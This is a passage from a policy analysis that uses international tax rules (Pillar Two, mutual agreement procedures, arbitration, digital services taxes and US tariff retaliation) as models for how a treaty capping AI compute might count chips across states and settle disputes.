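The difference comes from two definitions of tangible assets. The exclusion counts an asset only if it is in the same state as the company that owns it or, if another company leases it and records the lease as an asset, the same state as that company. The parent in A leases these chips, so neither the owner nor the lessee is in C. The 40,000 chips in A do count for A, because the parent that leases them is also there. The key counts assets in the state where the company that holds them is tax resident, wherever the assets are. Both definitions make an exception for a permanent establishment, whose assets count in its own state if they appear in its accounts.

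| Arrangement for the 60,000 chips in C | Asset exclusion | Allocation key |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary in B owns them, parent in A leases them | No state | B |
| Subsidiary in B owns them, affiliate in C leases them | C, up to the value of the lease | B |
| Subsidiary in B runs them through a permanent establishment in C | C | C |
| Affiliate in C owns and runs them | C | C |

The table assumes that leased chips stay in the owner's accounts, as they do under an ordinary operating lease. A lease of twelve months or less may not appear in the lessee's accounts, in which case the lessee cannot claim an exclusion for it.

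The OECD expected assets to be in the same state as their owner or lessee in most cases. That is a poor assumption for a group that keeps title to its chips in a low-tax subsidiary. If a chip counts nowhere as a result, the tax rules still do little harm to governments, because the exclusion shrinks, which can only raise the top-up tax. The group therefore has a reason to correct the arrangement. Under a compute cap, it would have a reason to keep the arrangement, because an uncounted chip would lower the count.

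The key's definition can also produce odd results. Suppose that B and C have the undertaxed profits rule and A does not. B has a quarter of the two states' staff and, on paper, all the chips, though none are physically there. B's share is therefore 62.5%. If the key used the chips' physical location, B's share would be 12.5% and C's 87.5%. The key is easy to calculate because the OECD chose figures that large groups already report country by country. A compute agreement could not rely on those reports, because they show where the chips' owner is resident rather than where the chips are.

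Under the asset exclusion, if an asset is in its owner's state and another company leases it, the owner may count only the part of the book value that exceeds the value of the lease. This prevents two companies from counting the same value. An agreement on AI compute could use a similar subtraction to divide a chip between its owner and its renter, although inspectors would need to see the lease.

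### The side-by-side package

American politicians objected to other governments collecting top-up tax from American companies. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to exclude US-parented groups from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on the ground that American tax law was already robust enough. On 5 January 2026 the OECD (2026) announced that the Inclusive Framework had agreed on a package that put the exclusion into effect.

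The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) lets a group choose the exemption if its ultimate parent is in a state that meets certain conditions, and it does not name the United States. The state must have a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of at least 15% based on companies' accounts, and a broad tax on its companies' foreign profits. There must also be no material risk that its groups will pay less than 15% overall on either their domestic or their foreign profits. The exemption applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, and other governments can apply for it in 2027 or 2028.

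Domestic top-up taxes still apply to every group. If A is the United States and B has such a tax, B collects the €199 million, and the United States must credit the payment on the same terms as other foreign taxes. If B has no such tax, neither A nor C can collect the €199 million under Pillar Two, and only American law applies.

Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, judge the package flawed but better than the alternatives. The Trump administration and members of Congress had threatened tax and trade penalties, and the system might have collapsed. The United States has also had a minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits since 2017, longer than any other country. Because dozens of states, including many tax havens, now have domestic top-up taxes, the exemption leaves much of the system intact.

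Milin and Georges object mainly that the American tax combines profits from all foreign countries. They give the example of a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. Under Pillar Two, it owes another $15 in the untaxed country. Under a 15% tax on the combined profit, it owes only $10, because the high tax in one country partly makes up for the lack of tax in the other. The actual American rate is also lower, at 12.6% to 14%. They doubt that the United States meets the condition on material risk, especially after the tax breaks Congress passed in 2025.

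The package also weakens the pressure on low-tax states to levy a domestic top-up tax. B cannot drop its tax for American groups alone, because other governments would then stop recognising it. If B hosts many European and Asian groups, dropping the tax altogether would let other states collect top-up tax on those groups instead. But if nearly all its groups are American, B now has less to lose by dropping it. The OECD plans to complete a review by 2029 that will look for signs of this effect, such as profits rising in low-tax states without a domestic top-up tax and groups restructuring to benefit from the exemption.

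### The same order for chips

A compute agreement could adopt a similar order. The host state would declare the chips on its territory, and the parent's state would add any of the group's chips that no host had declared:

Chips added to the parent's state = group's chips worldwide − chips declared by host states

Suppose A declares the 40,000 chips on its territory but C declares only 20,000 of its 60,000. The 40,000 that C leaves out would count toward A, raising A's total to 80,000. The two states' totals would again add up to 100,000.

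The calculation depends on knowing how many chips the group has worldwide. Pillar Two starts from consolidated accounts, which cover almost every company a group controls. Each group could similarly file a worldwide register of its chips, and inspectors could compare it with chipmakers' sales records. Without such a register, A could not tell that C had left out 40,000 chips.

The incentives would differ from those in tax. B adopts a domestic top-up tax because it would otherwise lose revenue to A. Under a cap, C would be glad to have its chips count toward A, so the rules would have to require C to declare them, not just allow it to. Any chips C left out would take up room under A's cap, so A would have a reason to question the parent company and check C's figures. Under a simple count by location, A would have much less reason to do either.

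This safeguard fails if A and C both leave the chips out. It also fails if the host state and the parent's state are the same, as with a national AI company that has all its chips at home. Pillar Two would not cover such a company either, because it applies only to groups with operations in more than one state. It also exempts government bodies, and a compute agreement that copied this exemption would leave out state-owned chips.

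### Enforcing the last step

States are willing to apply the undertaxed profits rule because they receive money when they do. Under a cap on compute, few governments would volunteer to add 40,000 foreign chips to their own totals. Dividing those chips among states by a formula would therefore account for all of them on paper, but the arrangement would probably not last.

The other parties could instead restrict the group until some state declared the chips, by refusing it licences for new chips, permits for new data centres or contracts with customers on their territory. This would work somewhat like the disallowed deductions in C, which make a local affiliate pay more tax because of the group's low-taxed profit elsewhere. To keep the response proportionate, the parties could together withhold permission for 40,000 new chips and divide that total according to how many chips the group already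 had in each state.

D would have more influence here than under Pillar Two, because a ban on purchases in D would cost the group half its sales. A national company with no foreign customers would be harder to reach. Other parties could still cut off its chip supply, but only with the cooperation of the states that control that supply, above all the United States.

If American groups had an exemption like the one in the side-by-side package, the parent's state would not have to add undeclared chips and other parties could not act against the group. In the example, if A were the United States and C declared only 20,000 chips, the total would fall to 60,000 and nobody would have to account for the other 40,000.

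The exemption could affect most of the world's compute. Richardson and colleagues estimate that about 54% of capacity is in the United States and that American companies operate another 22% abroad. Host states would still declare the 22%, just as they still collect domestic top-up taxes. But the United States would be the host state for the 54% and, in most cases, the parent company's state too, so the count would depend on its own declaration.

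Other governments accepted the tax exemption partly because the United States already had a minimum tax they could compare with their own. A similar condition for compute would be an American inventory that used the agreement's units and that other parties could inspect. Those parties would also need to review it more often than the OECD plans to review the tax exemption, because by a first review after three years the example group would already have written off more than half the value of its chips.

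## Relief from double taxation and the settlement of overlapping claims

Pillar Two sets the order in which states may collect tax that another state has left uncollected. Tax treaties have dealt for much longer with the opposite problem, where two states tax the same profit. They contain rules to prevent this and a procedure for negotiating cases the rules do not settle.

### Exemption and credit

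When a treaty lets a source state tax part of a foreign company's profit, the company's residence state has to give relief. Under the *exemption method*, the residence state does not tax that profit. Under the *credit method*, it taxes the profit but subtracts the tax the company paid to the source state, up to the amount of its own tax on that profit.

Suppose the parent in A runs the chips in C remotely and earns €150 million through a permanent establishment there. A's tax rate is 25%. The table shows the parent's total tax in the two states at two possible rates in C.

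| C's rate | C collects | Total without relief | Total with exemption | Total with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €30 million | €67.5 million | €30 million | €37.5 million |
| 30% | €45 million | €82.5 million | €45 million | €45 million |

The parent pays C's rate under exemption and the higher of A's and C's rates under a credit. If C charges 30%, A collects nothing under the credit, but A does not refund the €7.5 million by which C's tax exceeds its own.

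The two methods differ most when C does not use its right to tax. Under the OECD Model's exemption method, the residence state must generally exempt profit that the treaty allows the source state to tax, even if the source state chooses not to tax it. If C charged nothing, the parent would therefore pay no tax on the €150 million under the exemption method, whereas A would collect the full €37.5 million under the credit method.

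A compute agreement could use either method, but the credit method is much safer for a cap. The safeguard modelled on Pillar Two works like a credit, because A counts the group's whole fleet and subtracts only the chips that C has declared. If A instead exempted all the group's chips on C's territory, any chip that C did not declare would appear in neither count.

### A company with two home states

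Exemption and credit work only if the two states agree on which of them is the residence state. Suppose the subsidiary is incorporated in B but managed by executives in A. If B determines residence by incorporation and A by management, each can treat itself as the subsidiary's home state and tax the entire €2 billion profit.

Treaties contain a *tie-breaker* for such companies. Under older treaties, the home state is usually the one where the company has its place of effective management, which here would be A. In 2017 the OECD replaced this test in its Model with a decision by the two tax authorities, who consider where the company is managed, where it was incorporated and any other relevant factors. Until the authorities agree, the company gets only the treaty relief they allow, so companies have a good reason to avoid having two home states.

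An agreement that counted chips toward the parent company's home state would need a tie-breaker too. It would also need a default for companies with no home state, like Apple's Irish subsidiaries, because a tie-breaker only applies when more than one state claims the company.

### One profit in two companies

Two states may also tax two different companies on the same profit, which lawyers call *economic* double taxation. Double taxation is *juridical* when both states tax the same company on the same profit.

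In the transfer pricing example, the affiliate in C spends €2 billion on running the data centre, adds 15% and charges the parent €2.3 billion. Suppose officials in C decide that the mark-up should have been 20% and tax the affiliate on another €100 million. The parent has already paid tax on that €100 million in A, because it deducted only €2.3 billion from its profit. A credit does not help, since the parent itself paid no tax in C.

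The remedy is a *corresponding adjustment*. A lets the parent deduct €2.4 billion, which lowers the parent's taxable profit by €100 million and A's tax revenue by €25 million. But A has to do this only if it agrees that independent companies would have paid the new charge. If A accepts a mark-up of only 17.5%, it lowers the parent's taxable profit by €50 million, and both states still tax the other €50 million.

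Double counting of this kind would be easier to detect for chips than for profits, because each chip has a serial number. Officials cannot tell from the accounts alone whether €100 million in one company is the same profit as €100 million in another. But if B counted a chip because its owner was there and C counted it because its operator was there, officials could find the overlap by comparing the serial numbers on their lists.

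### The mutual agreement procedure

If A and C disagree about the mark-up, the group can ask for a *mutual agreement procedure* (MAP), in which the two states' *competent authorities* negotiate. Each government names its own competent authority, usually an office in its tax administration or finance ministry. Under the OECD Model, a company has three years from the first notice of the disputed tax to apply. Many older treaties require it to apply in its state of residence, but since 2017 the Model has let it apply in either state.

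The authority that receives the request first decides whether the complaint is justified. If it is, the authority tries to solve the problem alone, as C could by dropping its adjustment. If it cannot, the two authorities exchange written positions and negotiate. The company supplies information but normally does not take part in the negotiations. If the authorities settle on a mark-up of 17.5%, C withdraws half of its €100 million adjustment and A gives the parent a deduction for the other half. Under the Model, they must carry out the settlement even if the domestic deadline for refunds has passed.

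Most treaties oblige the two authorities only to "endeavour" to agree. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published a new edition of its manual on the procedure with 59 best practices, which it describes as aspirational.

Authorities nevertheless settle most cases. The OECD (2025) reported that authorities fully resolved 76% of cases in 2024 and closed only 4% without agreement. These statistics cover 141 jurisdictions and practically all the world's cases. BDO's *Transfer Pricing News* reports 1,265 new transfer pricing cases and 1,119 closed ones that year. KPMG's *The OECD Tax Certainty Day reassures* gives the growth in new cases, shown here with the OECD's other figures.

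| 2024 | Transfer pricing cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| New cases, change from 2023 | +29.1% | +8.1% |
| Open cases, change over the year | +3.9% | +2.7% |
| Average time to close | 30.9 months | 24.5 months |

Governments aim to close cases in an average of 24 months or less. Bloomberg Government's *OECD's Tax Dispute Resolution Programs Are a Welcome First Step* (2025) lists three states that met this target for transfer pricing cases in 2024. Authorities closed a record number of cases in 2025, and closed them faster, according to the OECD's *Advance Pricing Arrangement Statistics*.

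Even so, this procedure would be too slow for a compute agreement, because the average transfer pricing dispute would last half of the chips' five-year life.

### The minimum standard and its reviews

Poor access to MAP was one problem the BEPS project addressed. Under the *Action 14 minimum standard*, members of the Inclusive Framework have committed to resolve treaty disputes promptly, effectively and efficiently. They must publish their MAP rules, a profile of their programme and yearly statistics, as RegFollower explains, and other members review their compliance. The standard does not require arbitration, because governments could not agree on it.

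Reviewers often found treaties that lacked wording the standard requires, such as a promise to carry out a settlement despite domestic deadlines. Governments have since changed about 500 treaties to include an effective way to resolve disputes, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Over 500 Tax Treaties Include Dispute Resolution Tool, OECD Says* (2025). In June 2025 the OECD published reviews of another 36 jurisdictions. Jurisdictions with little experience of MAP now go through a simpler review meant to help them build a programme, according to RegFollower.

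The reviews have improved access more than speed. Transfer pricing cases took an average of 33 months in 2018, according to International Tax Review's *OECD statistics show continued effectiveness of MAP cases globally and in US*, and the average was only about two months shorter in 2024. Reviewers can check whether a treaty contains a clause or whether a government has published its rules, but it is harder for them to make two governments with opposing interests settle quickly.

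### Agreeing on the price in advance

A group can avoid some disputes through an *advance pricing agreement*, in which tax officials approve its method for setting internal prices, usually for several years. In a bilateral agreement, both states approve the method. If A and C accepted the affiliate's 15% mark-up in advance, C could not later demand 20% as long as the group kept to the agreed conditions.

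These agreements take even longer than MAP cases. The OECD reports that in 2025 governments received 1,168 new requests and granted 943, after an average of 40 months. More than 4,300 requests were still open at the end of the year.

The time also depends on staffing. The United States completed 110 agreements in 2025, down from 156 in 2023. It received 178 applications and had 622 pending, a backlog that RegFollower attributes to staff shortages. Japan, which began 2024 with the most open requests in the world, closed a quarter of them that year and took 33 months on average, according to KPMG.

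Two states could similarly agree, before a data centre opened, which of them would count its chips. They could do this much faster than tax officials, since they would have no price to estimate. But tax authorities keep advance pricing agreements confidential, and such secrecy would be dangerous under a cap. A and C could agree on a method that left some chips out of both counts, so they would have to show the agreement to the other parties.

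### Arbitration

Some treaties provide for binding arbitration if the authorities cannot agree. Under the OECD Model, the company can demand it for any issues still open after two years. The panel's decision binds both states unless the company rejects the resulting settlement. In the European Union, companies can also use a directive on tax disputes, which the European Commission proposed to amend in 2026, according to Meijburg's *Insights from the Dutch MAP Annual Report 2025*.

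In *baseball arbitration*, named after the method for settling players' salaries in American baseball, each side proposes a figure and the panel must choose one of the two. Suppose A proposes a profit of €300 million for the affiliate in C, and C proposes €400 million. If the panel thinks the right figure is €340 million, it chooses A's proposal, which is closer. C would have won by proposing €360 million. Both sides therefore have a reason to propose moderate figures, and if the two figures are close enough, the sides may settle without the panel.

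The method works well for disputes about an amount, but less well for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a permanent establishment exists, because the states cannot propose a moderate answer.

### The UN draft protocol

Governments are again debating arbitration at the United Nations. The draft protocol on tax disputes, published on 20 July 2026, covers advance pricing agreements, joint audits, MAP, mediation, conciliation and arbitration. According to EY, states could opt out of some of these mechanisms, and the UN would keep lists of mediators, conciliators and arbitrators.

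The mutual agreement procedure (MAP) had the broadest support at the August session in New York, according to the Tax Justice Network. The African Group, India, China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom wanted to make it a *core mechanism*, which every party to the protocol would have to accept. Negotiators have not yet settled the list of core mechanisms, but they have ruled out arbitration as one. They also disagreed about the draft's 24-month limit for MAP. The Netherlands called it too ambitious, and India and Nigeria proposed three years.

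The African Group opposes mandatory arbitration even as an option. The Philippines argued that it conflicts with constitutional sovereignty and with the final authority of domestic courts over revenue. *Submission Related to Workstream III* (Latif, 2026) also argues for rejecting it. Switzerland, France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Japan want arbitration as an optional last resort, because they think the prospect of arbitration makes authorities settle earlier. Switzerland and Russia suggested a compromise in which states could accept arbitration case by case.

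Much of the disagreement is over who may start arbitration. Under the draft protocol, either state's authority could demand it without the other's agreement, which the African Group regards as forcing arbitration on a state that has not consented. Germany, Singapore and the United Kingdom would give this right to the taxpayer instead. The Tax Justice Network (2026) opposes letting taxpayers trigger any of the protocol's mechanisms and predicts that no state will accept mandatory arbitration as drafted. The South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries, wants the protocol itself to specify who can use each mechanism and when, because some countries have no other legal basis for these mechanisms.

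The services protocol makes these questions more urgent because its overlapping grounds for taxation would probably cause more disputes. According to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026), a coalition of more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions has a broader concern that both protocols could tie countries to transfer pricing and the existing bilateral treaties, and it wants clauses to prevent this.

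The objection about domestic courts would be weaker in a compute agreement. States taxed companies long before they signed tax treaties, so tax arbitrators take over a decision that national courts used to make. A state's compute total would exist only because of the agreement, so national courts would have no earlier role for arbitrators to take over. Governments might still object to showing arbitrators where their largest data centres are and what runs in them.

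### Two disputes over 60,000 chips

Suppose a compute agreement allows A 90,000 chips and C 70,000, and the example group owns all the chips in both states. The two states' rules could conflict in either direction.

| Dispute | A counts | C counts | Total for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count the chips in C | 100,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 |
| Neither counts the chips in C | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

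In the first dispute, A counts the 60,000 chips because the parent company is there, and C counts them because they are on its territory. This puts A 10,000 chips over its limit, although only 40,000 chips are in A. The group has a strong reason to complain, since A may refuse to let it install more chips or may order it to switch some off. A also has a reason to negotiate, because both states would be within their limits if the chips counted only toward C.

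C would prefer to count them only toward A, which would free 60,000 places under its own limit. Arbitrators would need a rule for choosing between the two positions. A tax panel can ask what independent companies would have charged, but no such benchmark shows whether a chip should count toward its host state or its parent company's state. The agreement would therefore have to specify which connection takes priority.

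Bilateral negotiation would also become cumbersome if B and D claimed the chips too, because four states form six pairs. A single procedure for all the states involved would avoid contradictory settlements.

In the second dispute, A does not count the 60,000 chips because they are abroad, and C does not count them because a foreign group controls them. The group is free to expand, and C has room for another 70,000 chips. Neither the group nor the two states would complain about this, just as taxpayers do not complain to the authorities about paying too little tax.

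The UN draft provides for consultations in cases that no tax treaty covers, and governments rather than taxpayers would start them. This comes closer to what a compute agreement needs, but every authority involved must consent to the consultations, so A or C could block them.

Uncounted chips harm the other states, because C could host 130,000 chips despite a limit of 70,000. Any party should therefore be able to start a case without the consent of A or C. For example, D could start one if chipmakers' sales records showed 100,000 chips but the states had declared only 40,000. Under the agreement, a case could even open automatically whenever such a gap appeared.

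It could also count disputed chips toward both states until they settled. A's total would then rise to 100,000 and C's to 60,000. The second dispute would become like the first, and the group and A would have a reason to end it. C could still wait, because it would be within its limit, so the agreement would need a deadline of a few months, followed by binding arbitration. Each side's proposal would have to assign all 60,000 chips to some state. Otherwise, A and C could settle by agreeing that the chips counted toward neither of them.

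## Digital services taxes and United States trade retaliation

Tax credits and the mutual agreement procedure apply only to taxes that a treaty covers. Most treaties do not cover *digital services taxes* (DSTs), which are taxes on the gross revenue that large digital companies earn from local users. Governments introduced DSTs as a stopgap until a common rule took effect. Amount A was meant to be that rule, but it is still not in force, so the taxes have stayed. The United States has repeatedly threatened tariffs against countries that levy them.

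*Under threat* (2025), a briefing by the British research group TaxWatch, says the United Kingdom and around 30 other countries have introduced digital services taxes (DSTs). Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) mentions "more than a dozen" countries. The total depends on how broadly one defines the tax.

### How the French and British taxes work

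France adopted a digital services tax in 2019 (LégiFiscal, a French legal information site), and Britain adopted one in 2020 (UK government, *Digital Services Tax Review Report*, 2025).

| | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 3% of local revenue | 2% of local revenue |
| Worldwide threshold | €750 million | £500 million |
| Local threshold | €25 million | £25 million |
| Taxed activities | Targeted advertising, sale of user data for advertising, platforms that connect users | Search engines, social media, online marketplaces |

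A group owes the tax only if it exceeds both thresholds. Britain taxes a marketplace's fees but not the value of the goods sold through it, and it doesn't tax a retailer's sales through its own website.

Digital services taxes assign revenue to the country where the users are. Under BOFiP, the French tax authority's published guidance, the French tax covers advertising if a user saw at least one advertisement on a device in France. For some other services, the test is whether the user opened an account from France. Britain lets corporate groups use the information they already have to determine where users are.

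France's digital services tax raised about €700 million in 2024, and a budget amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, gave a forecast of €881 million for 2026. The British tax raised £380 million in 2021–22, £808 million in 2024–25 and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026), £944 million in 2025–26.

Two countries can tax the same marketplace fee if the buyer is in one and the seller in the other. Britain therefore halves its charge if the other country has a similar tax. States could do the same for a chip linked to both state C and state D. If each counted half the chip, the total would be one chip, but if only C did and D counted all of it, the total would be one and a half.

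### Why governments tax revenue

The treaty rule on permanent establishments applies to taxes on income. Governments with digital services taxes maintain that a tax on revenue is not an income tax, so the rule does not restrict them. Some tax lawyers disagree. Companies pay the tax on top of their home income tax, because their home state normally gives no credit for a tax that the treaty does not cover.

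Revenue is also harder to manipulate than profit, because fees paid to an affiliate abroad do not reduce it. The UK government reports that it has found no avoidance or fraud since the tax began. Receipts in 2021–22 were almost 40% above the original forecast, which had allowed for some avoidance.

The drawback of a digital services tax (DST) is that it taxes revenue without deducting costs. As a share of profit, the tax equals its rate divided by the company's profit margin. A 3% DST takes 10% of the profit of a company with a 30% margin and all the profit of a company with a 3% margin, and a company that makes a loss still pays. Britain offers a lower charge to services with a margin below 2.5%.

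Neither tax covers cloud computing, so the example group would owe nothing on its current business. If State D introduced a 3% DST that covered cloud computing, it would collect €600 million on the group's €20 billion of local revenue. At a 25% tax rate, D would collect €450 million under Article 12B and €250 million under Amount A. D could also introduce the DST without other states' consent, whereas both alternatives require a treaty.

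### The first round of tariffs and the 2021 truce

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US government to retaliate against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable or discriminatory and a burden on American commerce. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) began with the French tax in 2019 and concluded that it discriminated against American companies. USTR prepared 25% tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags, but suspended them in January 2021 before they took effect.

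In June 2020 USTR began investigating ten more jurisdictions. By January 2021 it had found that the taxes of Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom discriminated against American companies and were inconsistent with international tax principles. USTR reported that it dropped the cases against Brazil, the Czech Republic, the European Union and Indonesia because none of them had put a DST into effect (USTR 2021). In June 2021 it announced tariffs on goods from the other six and suspended them the same day.

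In October 2021, two weeks after the agreement on Pillar One, the United States reached a compromise with Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. Turkey and India joined in November. The governments could keep their existing digital services taxes until Pillar One took effect, and the United States withdrew its tariffs.

The truce also included a credit for companies that paid more in DST during the interim period than they would have owed under Amount A. If a company paid €100 million in DST but would have owed only €60 million under Amount A, it could subtract the extra €40 million from its new tax once Amount A applied. Amount A never took effect, so no company has received this credit.

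The truce originally ran to the end of 2023. Most of the parties extended it to June 2024 and then let it lapse. It was weak because the taxes would end only when Amount A began, which required American ratification. The European governments kept collecting the taxes in the meantime, and after the truce lapsed the United States could threaten tariffs again.

### Canada and India give way

In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider reopening the Section 301 cases. Canada was an obvious target because it had refused to join other countries in extending a freeze on new DSTs, and in 2024 it enacted a 3% tax that applied retroactively from 2022. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax.

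India had two such taxes, called equalisation levies. One took 6% of payments to foreign companies for online advertising. The other took 2% of foreign companies' online sales and was broad enough to cover cloud services. India ended the 2% levy in August 2024, before Trump returned to office, and the 6% levy in April 2025, during trade negotiations with Washington. The first repeal came before the latest tariff threats, so either earlier American pressure had begun to work or India had begun to lose interest in the levies.

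Neither country gained lasting protection from US tariffs. In August 2025 the United States raised tariffs to 35% on some Canadian goods and 50% on many Indian goods, citing other reasons. *Jamieson Greer at the IOP Forum* (Furman, 2026) describes a Harvard event on 3 December 2026 where the US Trade Representative was still answering questions about tariffs on Canada.

### The threats of 2026

On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, and wrote that it would override existing trade deals. The European Union had given final approval to its own deal with the United States the day before (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, replied on 1 July that the EU wanted good relations but was sovereign, according to *Costa*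 (La Provincia Unica Tv, 2026).

It is unclear which law would allow such a tariff to take effect immediately. The Supreme Court had struck down Trump's earlier country-by-country tariffs in February, and the temporary tariff that replaced them could last only 150 days. Section 301 is still available, but it requires an investigation first. France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom already had DSTs when Trump made the threat, and he has not carried it out against them.

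Two other American actions are easy to confuse with this dispute. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that on 24 July Trump announced an investigation of the EU over billions of dollars in fines on technology companies. Those fines are penalties for breaking EU rules, not taxes. In November USTR (2026) announced Section 301 findings against 14 economies, but these concerned excess manufacturing capacity.

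In October 2026 the finance committee of France's Assemblée nationale voted to raise the digital services tax from 3% to 15%, which would have increased receipts from about €890 million to nearly €4 billion (Erculisse, 2026, *La taxe GAFAM pourrait passer de 3 % à 15 %*). The full chamber rejected the increase later that month (Musset, 2026, *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés*). Fear of retaliation may have influenced some deputies, though others had argued for a higher rate, and one earlier amendment described doubling it as a proportionate response to tariffs.

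French deputies also voted 11 to 10, against the government's advice, for a levy of 5.5 cents on each gigabyte of data sent to users in France. A family watching one 15-gigabyte film a week would pay €43 a year if companies passed on the full cost, according to *France : l'Assemblée nationale adopte un amendement de taxe de 5,5 centimes*. The levy was far from final, and parliament was still working on the 2027 budget on 3 December, according to *Budget 2027* (Jonniaux, 2026).

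The main dispute is now about an EU-wide levy. Costa has proposed a 3% levy on revenue from digital advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of user data to help fund the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. It would apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million from digital services in the EU. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* reports an estimate by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposes the levy, that it would raise about €35 billion over seven years.

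Every member state would have to agree to the proposed EU digital levy. Spain, Denmark, Italy and France support the idea and Germany is open to it, while Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are reluctant (Kitson, *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, 2026). Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies, and its EU affairs minister called damage to business from such a tax "self-defeating" (Euronews, *EU budget talks*, 2026). The Irish business lobby Ibec warned of a "severe risk" of provoking Trump (The Irish Times, *'Severe risk' proposed EU digital tax provokes Trump, business lobby warns Martin*, 2026). EU leaders hope for a deal on the whole budget this month, but the directive on the levy would not return to ministers until 2027.

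### Discrimination or a fair share

The United States argues that the thresholds and choice of activities in digital services taxes have much the same effect as naming American companies. Under the French tax, for example, a French platform with €700 million in revenue, all of it in France, owes nothing, while an American platform with €1 billion worldwide but only €30 million in France owes €900,000. The taxed activities are also ones in which American companies lead.

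Governments reply that the rules apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters, and that the thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance. A size threshold is not unusual in itself, since Pillar Two also has one, at €750 million in revenue. In Britain, 32 companies paid the digital services tax in 2025–26, up from 28 the year before, and the proportion from outside the United States rose, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026). The rising non-US share weakens the claim that the tax singles out American companies, but these figures do not show how much each company paid.

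The two sides also disagree about whether the market state has a claim at all. The British government argues that users help create the value of a search engine, social network or marketplace, for instance by supplying content and data. The tax is meant to reach value that existing treaties leave untaxed. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) responds that the BEPS reforms and changes in American tax law have altered the situation since 2020, and criticises the British review for not asking whether the original justification still holds.

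The argument about users is stronger for a social network than for cloud computing. A social network depends on its users' posts for its value, whereas a company in D that rents 5,000 chips contributes little besides payment. D would need to justify taxing cloud services in another way, such as by pointing to the revenue it loses when foreign providers replace local ones.

### Who pays

Companies have openly passed on some of the cost of digital services taxes. Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by 3% in 2019 and for British sellers by 2% in 2020, and Google added surcharges to advertising bills in several countries. Some Amazon sellers in France in turn passed on the charge (Guyot, 2026, *Taxe numérique européenne à 3%*). The UK government acknowledges that some groups have passed on part of the tax.

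A surcharge does not show who bears the cost, because sellers may absorb the higher fee or move to another platform instead of raising prices. The campaign paper *Digital services tax* claims that British consumers pay most of the tax, but price rises by some companies do not establish that. The British government's evidence that the tax has done limited harm is also weak. Online advertising grew strongly after 2020, but it might have grown faster without the tax, and the government concedes that the growth is not conclusive.

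### Who kept the tax

| State | Tax before the 2025 threats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3%, not yet collected | Announced repeal before the first payments |
| India | 6% on advertising, after ending its 2% levy | Removed |
| France | 3%, collected since 2019 | Kept, without an increase |
| United Kingdom | 2%, collected since 2020 | Kept unchanged |
| Italy and Spain | 3%, collected for several years | Kept |

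Canada was the most exposed to US retaliation because it sent about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States. It also had not yet collected any DST revenue that it would have to replace if it dropped the tax, whereas European governments had come to depend on revenue from their DSTs. Britain kept its DST through the 2025 trade talks, and the government told parliament that the tax would stay until there was a global deal. Bloomberg Law's *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid OECD Delays* (2025) reports that the government now hopes for that deal in 2027. The EU also conducts trade policy as a bloc, so a US tariff on French goods would involve 26 other governments.

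This explanation fits India less well, because India sends a much smaller share of its exports to the United States than Canada does. India may have valued a trade deal more than the levy. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of a country's dependence on American trade from the effects of its tax's age and the timing of its negotiations.

### Retaliation over a compute limit

Without a common rule for compute, states could act alone, as they did with digital services taxes. State C could cap the chips on its territory, and State D could charge providers for every chip-hour its residents use or ban purchases from groups above a certain size. A size threshold would mostly catch American companies, because they own the largest chip fleets, so the United States could again complain of discrimination.

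The United States could also retaliate by restricting chip exports, as well as by imposing tariffs. Trump's August 2025 threat against countries that have digital taxes included restrictions on exports of American technology and chips, and TaxWatch also mentions the threat of technology embargoes. Such restrictions could be worse than a tariff for a state that wants more data centres. A state that wanted to limit compute would have less to fear from losing chips, though it might still depend on American cloud services.

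The comparison with DSTs is limited. Britain can collect its tax without American help because the users are in Britain. In the example, C and D could use their own laws to restrict the 60,000 chips in C and the €20 billion of sales in D, but they could not restrict the 40,000 chips in A, only make them less profitable to run. Because more than half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, other states acting alone could raise money or restrict access to their markets, but they could not cap the world's compute.

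The United States would also have a stronger reason to retaliate against states that tried to impose a compute limit on it from outside. A DST costs American companies money, whereas a compute limit would restrict what they and the American government could build at home. The states seeking the limit would have some leverage that they lack in the tax dispute, because the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan and the machines that make them from the Netherlands. But Taiwan and the Netherlands both depend heavily on the United States for security and technology.

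If the United States accepted a limit itself, it would not want other states to undercount their chips, so it could threaten tariffs or chip restrictions to make them report honestly. The agreement would still need a way to hold the United States to its limit. The other parties would have a better chance acting together than Canada had alone, particularly if they had agreed in advance on the same restrictions on sales and supplies.

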